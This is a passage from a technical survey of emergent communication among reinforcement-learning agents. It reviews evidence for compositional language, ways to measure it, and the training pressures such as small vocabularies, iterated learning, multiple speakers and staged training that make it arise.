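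When several landmarks had the same colour, the speaker sent only the colour word, even though its goal was the position of just one of them. The listener went to the centroid of all the landmarks of that colour. Mordatch and Abbeel call this a very sensible strategy, and by the calculation above it is the best available response to a word that fits several places equally well. But the language gave the speaker no way to specify which of those landmarks was the goal.

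Agents compromised in a similar way when given contradictory orders. If two agents told a third to go to different landmarks, it went to a point between them. This suits a reward that penalizes squared distance. With landmarks at 0 and 1 on a line, the total penalty is 0 + 1 = 1 at either landmark, but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 halfway between them. The agents may not have learned this as a policy for handling conflicts. Their network pools incoming messages before it selects an action, so the averaging could simply be a result of its structure.

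Zhang, Lewis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning to Communicate and Solve Visual Blocks-World Tasks* that Mordatch and Abbeel examined generalization to new numbers of agents and to the presence of distractors. None of these tests required an agent to produce or understand a combination of words that it had never used.

### Pointing, guiding and pushing

Mordatch and Abbeel also ran experiments without the symbols, varying what the agents could perceive. The agents developed a different strategy in each condition.

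| What the receiving agent could perceive | What the agent with the goal did |
|---|---|
| Other agents' positions and gaze | Pointed, by looking at the landmark; the receiver went there |
| Other agents' positions but not their gaze | Guided, by moving to the landmark itself |
| Neither other agents nor symbols | Pushed the receiver to the landmark |

Guiding is notable because moving took effort and the reward depended on where the receiver ended up. Mordatch and Abbeel note that the agent with the goal got no explicit reward for going to the landmark itself. Pushing worked because the simulator includes collisions. It isn't communication, since the receiver doesn't have to understand anything.

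These experiments support the idea that the agents would use any available means, including symbols, to get the others into place. However, the experiments are the least documented part of the work. Mordatch and Abbeel illustrate each strategy with an example and give no success rates. They also report no experiment in which the agents could both see and speak, so it is unclear whether the language would have developed as fully if pointing had been available.

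### How strong is the evidence for composition?

The case for a compositional language rests largely on Mordatch and Abbeel's interpretation of the symbols. They write that the agents "largely settle on" a consistent symbol for each meaning, and they plot the symbols from 10,000 test trials before and after training. They don't report how often a symbol went with its supposed meaning, an overall score for compositionality, or how many training runs produced such a language. The number of runs matters because OpenAI says the agents frequently invented other kinds of language.

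Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, criticize the paper for basing its claim of compositionality on hand-labelled symbols, a method they say works only for very small vocabularies. Their own experiments show why success at a task is a poor substitute for measuring compositionality. They trained agents to identify pictures of letters by exchanging messages. The agents chose the right picture about 90% of the time, but they were communicating about something other than the letters, because a program trained to read the messages could not recover which letters were in the pictures.

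That failure is less likely in Mordatch and Abbeel's world, because their agents did not have to extract concepts from pictures. Each agent received its goal as a list with separate entries for the action, the place and the agent. This structured input may well have made composition easier, and *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (Bogin, Geva and Berant, 2018) raises it as a limitation. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which agents trained on lists of attributes developed more systematically structured languages than agents trained on images. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did have to work out part of the structure themselves, because their goals gave a position that they had to turn into a colour.

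Interpreting the symbols by eye was normal at the time and still is. Bailey and colleagues find it in 20 of the 35 studies they tabulate, though they call it speculative and compare it to a linguist's fieldwork on an unknown language. A numerical score could also have been misleading, because the most popular one today usually penalizes free word order, which the three-agent language had.

A more serious gap is the lack of a test on new combinations of known words. For example, such a test would leave "look at red" out of training while keeping "look at green" and "go to red", then check whether the agents could handle it. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), agents with a compositional language got new combinations fully right 74.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for agents with a non-compositional language and a large vocabulary, although both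 groups had scored 100% on the combinations they were trained on.

Mordatch and Abbeel's agents probably practised every combination many times. If all 1,024 worlds in a training round had been of the largest type, with equally frequent goals, each of the 27 instructions would have come up about 38 times per round for every agent that gave orders. With that much practice, the agents could have memorized all 27, so their success doesn't show that they could work out an instruction from its parts.

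The paper also has no table comparing the language with and without the vocabulary penalty. OpenAI's account gives only an informal before-and-after comparison. The researchers also changed the cost of speaking and the coordinate system along the way, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Mordatch and Abbeel say further work is needed to find out whether training on varied worlds is a general requirement for composition or specific to their set-up.

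Later evidence leaves the doubt about the penalty unresolved. Bailey and colleagues report that Luna and colleagues used a related penalty in 2020 and found that it made agents worse at new combinations. Bailey and colleagues attribute the difference to Luna's penalty also favouring short messages, which they say Mordatch and Abbeel's training did not do. But Mordatch and Abbeel did penalise every utterance, so this explanation is incomplete.

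The best evidence that the language was compositional comes from how the listeners behaved. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) distinguishes signals that merely consist of several parts from signals whose meaning a receiver can break down into parts. The labelled transcripts mainly show the first kind. But a listener that had received only GOTO started towards the middle of the landmarks, a response that suited every possible second word, and then changed course when the colour arrived. An arbitrary two-symbol code would not normally allow this, because its first symbol has no meaning of its own. When several landmarks shared a colour, the listener treated the colour word as applying to all of them, which is similar evidence for the colour words. Neither observation depends on the English labels, and together they make it likely that the agents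 used separate, reusable words for actions and colours. The evidence for agents' names is weaker, consisting of the transcripts and the finding that all agents of a named colour obeyed.

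## How can an invented language be tested?

Mordatch and Abbeel judged their agents' language mostly by inspecting it. Researchers now measure three separate things: whether a message carries information, whether the listener acts on it, and whether it consists of reusable parts. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. As Lazaridou and Baroni point out, a listener can ignore even a very informative message. Two agents can also understand each other perfectly with a holistic code, in which messages have no reusable parts.

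### Messages that carry information but change nothing

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, named the properties behind the first two questions. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would without one. Lowe and colleagues found a case in which one occurs without the other, which is surprising because there seems to be no reason to send informative messages that nobody uses.

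Pairs of agents learned to play small games. In each round, both agents saw two tables, which listed each agent's reward for every combination of their actions. They sent each other one symbol, then acted at the same time. The rewards changed at random each round, so it seemed useful for agents to announce their next action.

To measure positive signalling, they used speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

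$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

This score is zero if the message gives no information about the action. With two equally common actions, its maximum is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, reached when each message always goes with the same action. In the smallest games, with two actions per agent and four symbols, the trained agents averaged 0.20, while random messages scored 0.001. In one pair whose behaviour the researchers plotted, an agent clearly signalled its next move. Both the score and the plot suggested that the agents were communicating.

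Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced each symbol an agent received with a random one, so the symbols the agents sent could no longer influence anything. Speaker consistency was still 0.20, and the agents earned about the same reward as before.

They also tested the normally trained agents by changing a message while keeping everything else in the round the same. They then calculated how the receiver's choice of action shifted, a measure they call the causal influence of communication. Changing the message made practically no difference in 89% of the smallest games and in 99.9% of the largest, which had eight actions per agent.

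The correlation arose because a single network chose both the action and the symbol. To act well, the network had to sort situations by the action they called for, and a symbol chosen from the same information tends to vary with the action. Speaker consistency reached 0.17 even when the researchers left the symbol-choosing part untrained, but fell to 0.03 when they used separate networks for messages and actions. The receiver had little to gain from the symbols because it could predict the other agent's move almost as well from the reward tables alone.

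Mordatch and Abbeel's network also chose movements and symbols in one final module, so a correlation between the two would prove little there either. Their stronger evidence is that communication raised the team's score. Lowe and colleagues accept this as a sufficient sign of communication when researchers compare agents trained with and without a channel. Cutting off the channel after training is a less conclusive test, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages contained nothing useful.

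Correlations can also miss real listening. Suppose the green landmark is on the listener's left in half of all worlds and on its right in the other half. Across many worlds, the word for green is uncorrelated with either direction, even though the listener obeys it every time. Changing the word within a single world reveals the effect. However, the version of causal influence that Lowe and colleagues calculated covers only the listener's next action. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents could remember a word and use it later, so a researcher would have to follow the listener's path for several steps after changing the word.

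### Two scores for structure

The most common score for the third question is topographic similarity. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby defined it in 2006 for research on the evolution of language, and *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) applied it to neural networks. It measures how strongly similar meanings go with similar messages, as they tend to in a compositional language. For every pair of meanings, a researcher counts the attributes in which they differ, then counts how many symbols must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between these two distances, with a maximum of 1.

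The languages below cover four of the instructions from the earlier example. They use the same four messages and differ only in the last two rows.

| Instruction | Compositional | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| go to red | ta ko | ta ko |
| go to green | ta mi | ta mi |
| look at red | su ko | su mi |
| look at green | su mi | su ko |

Four instructions make six pairs. Four of these pairs differ in one attribute and two differ in both, so the distances between meanings are (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2). In the compositional language, the messages have the same distances, and the score is 1. In the scrambled language, the distances between messages are (1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1). Instructions with nothing in common have messages that share a word, and the score is −0.5.

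There are 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four instructions. Eight of them score 1 and the other sixteen score −0.5, so a random assignment averages zero. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (2021) instead uses an expected score of up to 0.2 as its baseline for random two-symbol languages with an alphabet of five. A positive baseline can arise if the calculation also compares each meaning with itself, which adds cases where both distances are zero. A small positive score is therefore weak evidence of composition.

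Positional disentanglement measures something more specific: whether each position in a message is reserved for one attribute. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, define it as

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}.$$

$L$ is the length of the message, $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$, and $I$ is again mutual information. $a_1^j$ is the attribute that $s_j$ gives the most information about, and $a_2^j$ is the attribute it gives the second most information about. Dividing by the entropy $H(s_j)$, which measures how much the symbol varies, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

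In the compositional language, the first word gives 1 bit of information about the action and none about the colour, and its entropy is 1 bit, so the first position scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The second word does the same for the colour, so the language scores 1 overall. In the scrambled language, the first word still identifies the action, but the second gives no information by itself, since "ko" goes with red as often as with green. The positions score 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

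Both measures are higher for the compositional language, but they differ in how low they score the scrambled one. The scrambled language keeps some of its positional score because "ta" and "su" kept their meanings, while its topographic score is lower than chance.

### How free word order lowers the scores

Suppose speakers of the compositional language may use either word order, so that "ta ko" and "ko ta" are equally common ways to say "go to red". Every word still has one fixed meaning, and no message is ambiguous.

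The first word can now be any of the four, all equally likely, so its entropy is 2 bits. Half the time it names the action and half the time the colour, which means it gives 0.5 bits of information about each. The difference between the two is zero, and the same holds for the second word, so the language's positional score drops from 1 to 0.

Chaabouni and colleagues also defined a measure for languages of this kind, called bag-of-symbols disentanglement. It uses the same formula, but replaces the symbol in each position with the number of times each symbol occurs anywhere in the message. The three measures give the following results for the toy languages.

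| Language | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, fixed order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compositional, free order | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| Scrambled | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher using only the positional measure would conclude that the free-order language was less compositional than the scrambled one. Topographic similarity also falls, because swapping two words counts as two edits even though the meaning stays the same.

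Chaabouni and colleagues illustrate the problem with larger hand-made languages for sixteen meanings. Two of them have the same topographic similarity, 0.75. One relies mostly on position and scores 0.79 on the positional measure and 0.13 on the bag-of-symbols measure. The other ignores order and scores 0.43 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

Synonyms can also lower these scores. According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a language that scores high on any of these measures is very likely to be compositional, but a low score may only reflect the kind of variation that natural languages also have.

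### New combinations of familiar parts

Researchers can also test what the agents do with their language. In a held-out-combination test, the speaker has to produce a message it has never sent, and the listener has to understand it. Mordatch and Abbeel did not run this kind of test. Chaabouni and colleagues kept 10% of all combinations out of training and tested only pairs of agents that had reached more than 99.9% accuracy in training, so that a failure on new combinations would not simply reflect poor learning.

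The toy world is too small for a convincing test. A listener trained on three of its four instructions could work out by elimination that the one new message, "su mi", means "look at green".

The structural scores describe the form of the messages, while this test measures how well a particular speaker and listener handle new cases. Agents can pass it with a code that looks irregular by every available score, as some of Chaabouni and colleagues' agents did. They can also fail it with a compositional language if the listener's network is too limited to work out new messages, a possibility that *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* raises. Keresztury and Bruni want to require such tests before anyone claims that an emergent language is compositional. That would expose languages whose users had only memorized the training cases, but passing would not prove that a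 language is compositional.

### Disputes over what the measures are worth

The measures often give conflicting results on real emergent languages too. Across the successful languages in their experiments, Chaabouni and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement. The bag-of-symbols measure correlated better with both, at 0.38 and 0.31. They also found that topographic similarity and the bag-of-symbols score fell when agents had more possible messages, although a good measure should depend on the structure of the language and not on the size of the channel.

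In *Emergent Language* (2024), Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues surveyed 181 publications and concluded that it remains an open question whether the proposed measures are valid or even needed. Topographic similarity and tests on new inputs are well established, but they found only two proposals for measuring syntax, and no later study had adopted either. It is also unclear what score a language should have. Peters and colleagues think the best value of a measure probably lies between the extremes and depends on the application.

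Researchers disagree about what counts as listening. Peters and colleagues include agents that actively process a message and then disregard it. By that standard, the agents in the matrix games might qualify, since Lowe and colleagues found that the connections carrying messages into their networks were about as strong as those carrying the rewards. The stricter definition, which requires the message to change what the receiver does, is more useful for judging whether communication helped a team.

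Researchers disagree more deeply about what composition is. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* tried seven measures on nine hand-made languages, some of which had features such as negation or words whose contribution depended on context. Under most of the measures, the more complex kinds of composition counted as a lack of composition. The exception was tree reconstruction error. To calculate it, a program looks for a representation of each basic concept, and a rule for combining them, that together reproduce the messages as closely as possible. A small remaining error means that the language is compositional.

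The difficulty is deciding which combining rules to allow. If any rule is acceptable, every language counts as compositional. The scrambled toy language, for instance, follows the rule that "ko" means red after "ta" and green after "su". Whether that is composition or a list of exceptions depends on how complex a rule may be, which can't be determined from the messages alone.

### Extracting the rules automatically

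None of these scores shows what a particular symbol means. Finding that out still takes a lot of manual analysis, which *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) tries to reduce. In its experiments, a speaker describes a picture and a listener picks it out from several candidates. The paper's program takes the speaker's messages and a list of each picture's attributes, then proceeds as follows.

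1. It groups the messages by the value of one attribute, for example all messages about pictures whose first shape is a square.
2. It looks for positions where every message in the group has the same symbol.
3. It records combinations of symbols when several positions vary together.
4. It discards positions where the symbol is the same in all groups, since these can't distinguish anything.

The result is a list of rules that connect patterns of symbols to attributes. One set of speakers described simple drawings of two shapes in messages of ten symbols, seven of which never changed. The program linked the other three to the shapes. One pattern indicated that both shapes were filled in and different from each other, but not which was which. No symbol indicated the shapes' relative positions, which may partly explain why listeners chose the right drawing only about 24% of the time.

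With photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners were right about 95% of the time, yet topographic similarity was close to zero. For one speaker, the program matched whole sequences of symbols to single values, such as "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues interpret this language as largely holistic and acknowledge that their method may struggle with such languages. Alternatively, the messages may have described visual features missing from the list of attributes, which people had to supply.

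The method also depends on consistent word order. If a symbol for "go to" came first in some messages and last in others, no position would hold that symbol in all the "go to" messages. The program would miss a word that a human reader might notice quickly.

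## When does compositional language arise, and what has to push for it?

In 2017, several groups besides Mordatch and Abbeel reported that agents had invented languages people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, published the same year by Satwik Kottur and colleagues, argued that such languages do not emerge easily. Their agents always learned to communicate, but developed a compositional language only after the researchers restricted them so tightly that little else would work.

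### A game of questions and answers

The game, Task and Talk, has two players and a world of 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or filled). The answerer sees one object. The questioner can't see it but has the task of finding out two of its attributes, such as its colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then guesses the two attributes. Both players gain 1 point if both attributes are right and lose 10 otherwise.

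Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on about four-fifths of the objects and tested them on the rest, under three sets of restrictions. The agents reached 100% accuracy on the training objects in all three settings, but their accuracy on the new objects differed between settings.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right | At least one right |
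|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. Its two replies could form 4,096 sequences, so it used them as codes for whole objects, and some objects had several codes. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a red filled triangle. Objects that had not appeared in training had no agreed code.

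In the second setting, the agents did not develop a compositional language, even though the vocabulary seemed suited to one, with one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each of the 12 values. The questioner used its first symbol to identify the task, and its second symbol followed no consistent pattern. For each task, the answerer then spread the 16 possible answers over pairs of symbols so that the second symbol meant nothing without the first.

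In the third setting, the answerer had only four symbols, and the researchers erased its memory between rounds. The symbols now had stable meanings. The questioner sent X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. The reply "1" always meant blue after X and triangle after Y. Most of the remaining errors came from the answerer, which sometimes gave the wrong colour when asked for one. The language was compositional, but the answerer's network did not always apply it correctly to new objects.

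A short argument, which is not in the paper, shows how few alternatives to a compositional code remained in the third setting. Suppose the questioner asks a fixed pair of questions for each task. An answerer without memory gives the same reply to a repeated question, so the two questions have to differ. Three symbols form three such pairs, and there are three tasks if order doesn't matter. Two tasks can't share a pair, because two replies make only 16 sequences, too few to identify all three attributes. Each symbol is therefore used in two tasks. Suppose symbol X is used in the colour-and-shape task and the colour-and-style task. Each task has 16 possible answers, which take up all 16 sequences, so a reply can't vary with the attribute that the task leaves out. The first task therefore prevents the reply to X from depending on style, and the second prevents it from depending on shape, so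 it can depend only on colour. Under these assumptions, any code that works for all 64 objects is compositional. The third setting shows that agents can find a compositional code when nothing else works, but not that they prefer one.

In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) found two weaknesses in the test. Kottur and colleagues did not report how much their results varied between training runs, and Cogswell and colleagues found significant variation. The test also rewarded partial composition. Agents with one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" could describe a new red filled triangle without a word for red. Cogswell and colleagues made the test harder by withholding every object with certain pairs of values, such as everything both green and dotted.

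They also separated two changes that Kottur and colleagues had made together in the third setting. A small vocabulary helped, while removing the answerer's memory made no difference when a single pair of agents trained together. The second result is a little surprising, because an answerer with memory could in theory still give each of the 16 answers an arbitrary pair of symbols. It suggests that the small vocabulary accounted for most of the effect in the third setting.

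### How rare compositional codes are

Kottur and colleagues concluded that a compositional language is only one of many solutions that earn the full reward. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, give formulas for counting them. With four objects and four messages, 24 codes are unambiguous and 8 of these are compositional, a third of the total. But the share falls very quickly as the world grows. For two attributes with eight values each, and two-symbol messages from an alphabet of eight, the formulas give

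$$\frac{2 \times (8!)^2}{64!} \approx \frac{3.3 \times 10^{9}}{1.3 \times 10^{89}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-80}.$$

An agent that picked an unambiguous code at random would almost never pick a compositional one. Neural networks don't pick at random, and Ren and colleagues found that their agents' languages always became somewhat more structured early in training, even without any special pressure. This slight bias toward structure was not enough to make the languages very compositional, but several of the methods below work by strengthening it.

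### Larger worlds

Task and Talk has only 64 objects, which may have made agents look worse at handling new combinations than they are. Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a simpler game in which the sender describes an object and the receiver reconstructs it. The objects had two to four attributes, with 4 to 100 values each. Accuracy on new combinations rose steeply with the number of possible objects (a rank correlation of 0.86) and became almost perfect in the largest sets. The effect remained when the researchers fixed the number of different training examples and varied only how many combinations they came from, so more training data doesn't fully explain it. An agent that sees red with a hundred different shapes has a stronger incentive to treat red as separate from shape than one that sees it with four.

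Surprisingly, many of these successful languages were not compositional. In the world with two attributes of 100 values each, languages with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72, out of a maximum of 1. In one of the more orderly languages, which used three-symbol messages, the receiver could identify the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol. The first symbol had little meaning of its own but helped resolve the remaining ambiguities in either attribute.

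Chaabouni and colleagues also tested for a correlation between compositionality and accuracy on new combinations within each of 141 settings, and found a significant one in only four. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they usually trained ten pairs of agents per setting, and with so few pairs a correlation must be about 0.8 or higher to pass their significance threshold. The wide spread of compositionality scores among the successful languages is better evidence that agents can generalize without composition.

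Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.93 between topographic similarity and accuracy on new objects. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because Ren and colleagues varied the strength of a training procedure that improves both measures, which makes a strong correlation unsurprising. Chaabouni and colleagues compared agents trained in the same way. Composition may also matter more in small worlds, such as the 64-object world Ren and colleagues used, where the training examples alone give agents less help with new combinations.

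Even in the large worlds, composition made a language easier to pass on. Chaabouni and colleagues took senders whose languages had generalized well, stopped their training, and paired them with new receivers that had to learn the language. The more positional structure a language had, the faster the new receivers learned it. The correlation was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, 0.71 for smaller ones, and 0.35 for receivers with a different kind of network. They suggest that composition may arise by chance and then persist because newcomers learn it easily.

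### Limiting the vocabulary

The idea that a limited vocabulary favours composition comes from research on human evolution. Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen (2000) put it in mathematical form in *The evolution of syntactic communication*. Stumpf, in *Language's place in nature*, uses the example of lions and zebras that run or sleep. Describing the four possible events takes either four whole signals or four words (two nouns and two verbs), so grammar brings no advantage. In Plotkin and Nowak's model, learners fail to pick up rare words. With equal numbers $n$ of nouns and verbs, the condition given earlier reduces to $2n/3 > 2$, so composition has an advantage only with more than three of each.

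In experiments with neural networks, the designers impose the limit directly by capping the number of symbols. The limit works differently here, by leaving too few messages for each object to have its own. In the third setting of Task and Talk, this forced the answerer to base its answers on the questions.

A cap is unreliable, though. If it is too loose, agents can still memorize. In the second setting, the 12 answer symbols allowed 144 sequences, and the agents used the spare room for a code without reusable parts. If the cap is too tight, the agents may not learn to communicate at all, much as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents got stuck when the researchers lowered the maximum number of symbols. In Chaabouni and colleagues' larger worlds, a compositional code would have needed no more messages than objects, but training succeeded only when the agents had several times as many messages available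 (5.9 times on average in the tightest settings that worked). *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that Resnick and colleagues similarly found that composition depends on an intermediate range. Agents can't encode the parts separately when the channel is too narrow, and they memorize when their networks are too large.

### Replacing the learners

Languages also change when new speakers have to learn them. In iterated learning, each generation of agents learns the previous generation's language, uses it, and passes it on. An agent that has heard only some of the messages can work out the others if the language is compositional, but has to guess them if it is holistic. Structured parts of the language therefore survive more often than unstructured ones.

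According to *From Signals to Structure* (2026), Kirby and colleagues argued in 2015 that compositional language requires pressure both to communicate and to keep the language learnable. Pressure for learnability alone favors a language with one word for everything, because that is the easiest to learn. In *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality*, simulated populations began with a holistic language for four meanings. When speakers took no account of ambiguity, the language collapsed until a single signal stood for all four.

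Ren and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks. Their speaker describes one of 64 objects, and their listener has to pick it out from several candidates. Each generation goes through the following steps.

1. The researchers reset both agents to random networks.
2. The new speaker trains for a limited time on messages recorded from the previous speaker, and the new listener practises with the new speaker.
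3. The two agents play the game together and learn from the shared reward, which removes ambiguous messages.
4. The speaker describes the objects, and the researchers record its messages for the next generation.

The limit in step 2 matters because networks learn the regular parts of a language first. When Ren and colleagues trained a speaker on a poorly structured language, its messages were at first more structured than the ones it was copying and only later became as irregular, so stopping early preserves the improvement. With 100 rounds of copying, the speaker learned too little, and the final topographic similarity was 0.20. It reached 0.94 with 2,000 rounds and fell to 0.84 with 8,000.

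With eight of the 64 objects left out of training, agents that were never reset described and identified these new objects correctly 13.6% of the time, compared with 84.7% when both speaker and listener were reset in every generation. Resetting only the speaker gave 59.8%, and resetting only the listener gave 9.4%, so in this game the benefit depended mainly on new speakers.

Cogswell and colleagues obtained a similar benefit without a separate copying stage. They trained five questioners and five answerers on Task and Talk in changing pairs, and periodically replaced one of each with an untrained agent. Nobody taught the newcomers, but they earned rewards sooner if they used the symbols their partners already understood. On the harder test, accuracy rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. It made little difference whether the researchers replaced the oldest agents, the worst or random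 ones. In one population, a new answerer and an old one made the same mistakes about green circles, purple circles and red triangles, which shows that the newcomers learned from older agents.

### Splitting the information among speakers

A more recent proposal uses several speakers who each see only part of the situation. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) trained agents on simulated videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. The ball's elasticity and friction each have five possible values, which the speakers never receive as numbers. The speakers send short messages to a receiver, which decides which of two balls is more elastic and which has more friction. With four speakers, each sees only two of the video's eight frames. Kaszyński counted a run as compositional if its positional disentanglement was above 0.4.

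| Speakers | Symbols sent by each | Compositional runs | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 of 20 | 87.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 43 of 80 (54%) | 76.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 20 of 20 | 98.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 80 of 80 | 98.3% |

Kaszyński attributes this to the receiver having to combine messages from speakers that can't coordinate what they send. A code in which symbols only make sense together is hard to maintain when they come from different networks, while a symbol that stands for one property is useful whatever the other speakers send. All 20 runs with randomly distributed frames were also compositional, so the result did not depend on each speaker watching a particular phase of the motion.

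The evidence that the number of speakers is responsible is incomplete. Kaszyński describes the run with one speaker sending four symbols as a control with the same total bandwidth as the team of four. But the team's speakers sent two symbols each, for a total of eight, twice as many as the control. The control is still some evidence that the number of speakers matters, because the single speaker had a longer message than any individual speaker in the other runs, yet composed less often than the pairs did. It doesn't rule out that the team of four benefited from its extra symbols.

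All the runs in the table also used iterated learning. Each sender trained with three receivers at once, and Kaszyński reset all three every 40 rounds of training. Without iterated learning, only 20% of the two-speaker runs became compositional. Kaszyński reports no four-speaker runs without it, so splitting the information works when combined with iterated learning, but it is unclear whether it works alone.

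The effect was also less uniform in other settings. In simulated collisions between two balls, four speakers produced compositional codes in all 20 runs with two kinds of visual network, but in only 13 of 20 with a third. With real video of falling objects, 9 of 10 four-speaker runs were compositional, compared with 3 of 10 two-speaker runs. But the four-speaker teams were no better at the task. They judged both properties correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with 55.0% for the two-speaker teams.

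The task also mattered. When agents had to compare photographs by continuous properties such as brightness, they developed compositional codes. When they had to identify the category of the object in the same photographs, they memorized a code for each category and scored 27.5% on new categories, where chance was 20%. Categories don't share parts the way combinations of brightness and colour do, so there was nothing for the reusable parts of a compositional code to describe.

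### Teaching the parts first

*CTD* ("composition through decomposition"; Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) trains agents to separate concepts before they combine them. In the first stage, the sender sees several objects that share exactly one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages its internal descriptions of them and sends the word whose entry in a learned codebook is closest to the average. Since the objects differ in shape, the average mostly reflects their colour, and the word comes to mean blue. In the second stage, the agents use the same codebook to describe objects with several words, including combinations they have not met.

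On artificial objects with five attributes, the agents identified their targets 100% of the time on new combinations, compared with 25% for agents that skipped the first stage. On pictures of coloured shapes, the figures were 99% and 26%. Agents that had completed only the first stage scored 100% and 81% on these two tests, without practice at combining words. The method did not help with pictures of QR codes, which carry the same kind of information but have no visible parts that correspond to the concepts; accuracy was 95% with the first stage and 98% without it.

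This is the clearest demonstration that agents can acquire reusable words and combine them correctly, but the designers supplied much of the structure. They chose which concepts the objects in the first stage would share, set the number of words equal to the number of concepts, and matched each message's length to the number of concepts it had to convey. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a basic set of concepts, and they call finding such concepts without supervision an essential next step.

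Mordatch and Abbeel attributed their agents' compositional language partly to training in easy worlds as well as hard ones, but they did not test this by removing the easy worlds. Carmeli and colleagues ran a similar test in a different game, and the agents that had never practised single concepts did much worse. This makes Mordatch and Abbeel's explanation more plausible, though their agents met easy and hard worlds at the same time rather than one after the other.

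### Is the need to communicate enough?

Researchers draw different conclusions from these results. Kaszyński argues that pressure to communicate leads to compositional language if agents perceive well enough and their messages have separate slots. Kottur and colleagues hold that compositional language does not emerge "without an explicit need for it", because agents find other codes that work equally well.

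The evidence favours Kottur and colleagues. A shared reward makes agents develop signals that tell situations apart, but a holistic code is enough for that. When researchers compared the same agents with and without an extra constraint, composition or accuracy on new combinations was usually much lower without it. Even Kaszyński's experiments fit this pattern, since they relied on repeated resets and on messages that already had two slots for two properties.

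Kaszyński is right that composition sometimes appears with little help, as it did in 20% of two-speaker runs without iterated learning. A constraint may therefore only make a possible outcome reliable. Kaszyński is also right that agents must need to communicate, because agents that only had to learn a language from one another would do best with a single word. No particular constraint seems necessary, since small vocabularies, turnover and staged training have each worked in experiments that lacked at least one of the others. A constraint can be a reward term, but it can also lie in the agents' memory, their lifespan, or the variety of the world they describe.

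In *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020) place communication on a spectrum from ants' scent trails to human language. They suggest that standard multi-agent reinforcement learning corresponds to the low end, and that language-like features such as composition appear when researchers add structural biases to the learning.

Grupen and colleagues trained several predators to catch one prey in a world that wraps around at the edges, so the prey couldn't escape for good. The predators were faster than the prey when training started, but were gradually slowed to 60% of its speed, at which point chasing it individually no longer worked. They couldn't send symbols, but each could see where all the others were. At low speeds, they caught the prey far more often than predators that couldn't see their teammates, and more often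 than a hand-written strategy of encircling it. Grupen and colleagues conclude that the trained predators communicate implicitly by adjusting to each other's movements, as wolves and dolphins do when they hunt.

The experiment supports the first half of their claim better than the second. It shows that agents can learn to coordinate by watching one another without any special encouragement, as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did when they pointed and guided. But the predators had no symbols with which to develop a language, so their failure to develop one is not evidence that standard training produces only simple signals. The evidence for that comes from experiments like Kottur's, in which agents had symbols and used them as a codebook. The predators may not even have been signalling. Each may have moved only to catch the prey, while its teammates took its position into account.

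## How did StarCraft units learn hit-and-run and cover attacks?

Grupen and colleagues' predators learned to hunt together by watching one another move. The StarCraft units in Peng and colleagues' BiCNet could also see their teammates, and their networks exchanged numbers before every action. Peng and colleagues rewarded the units only for dealing damage and avoiding it, and report that the units learned five kinds of coordinated behaviour, some familiar to experienced players.

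### A reward for damage

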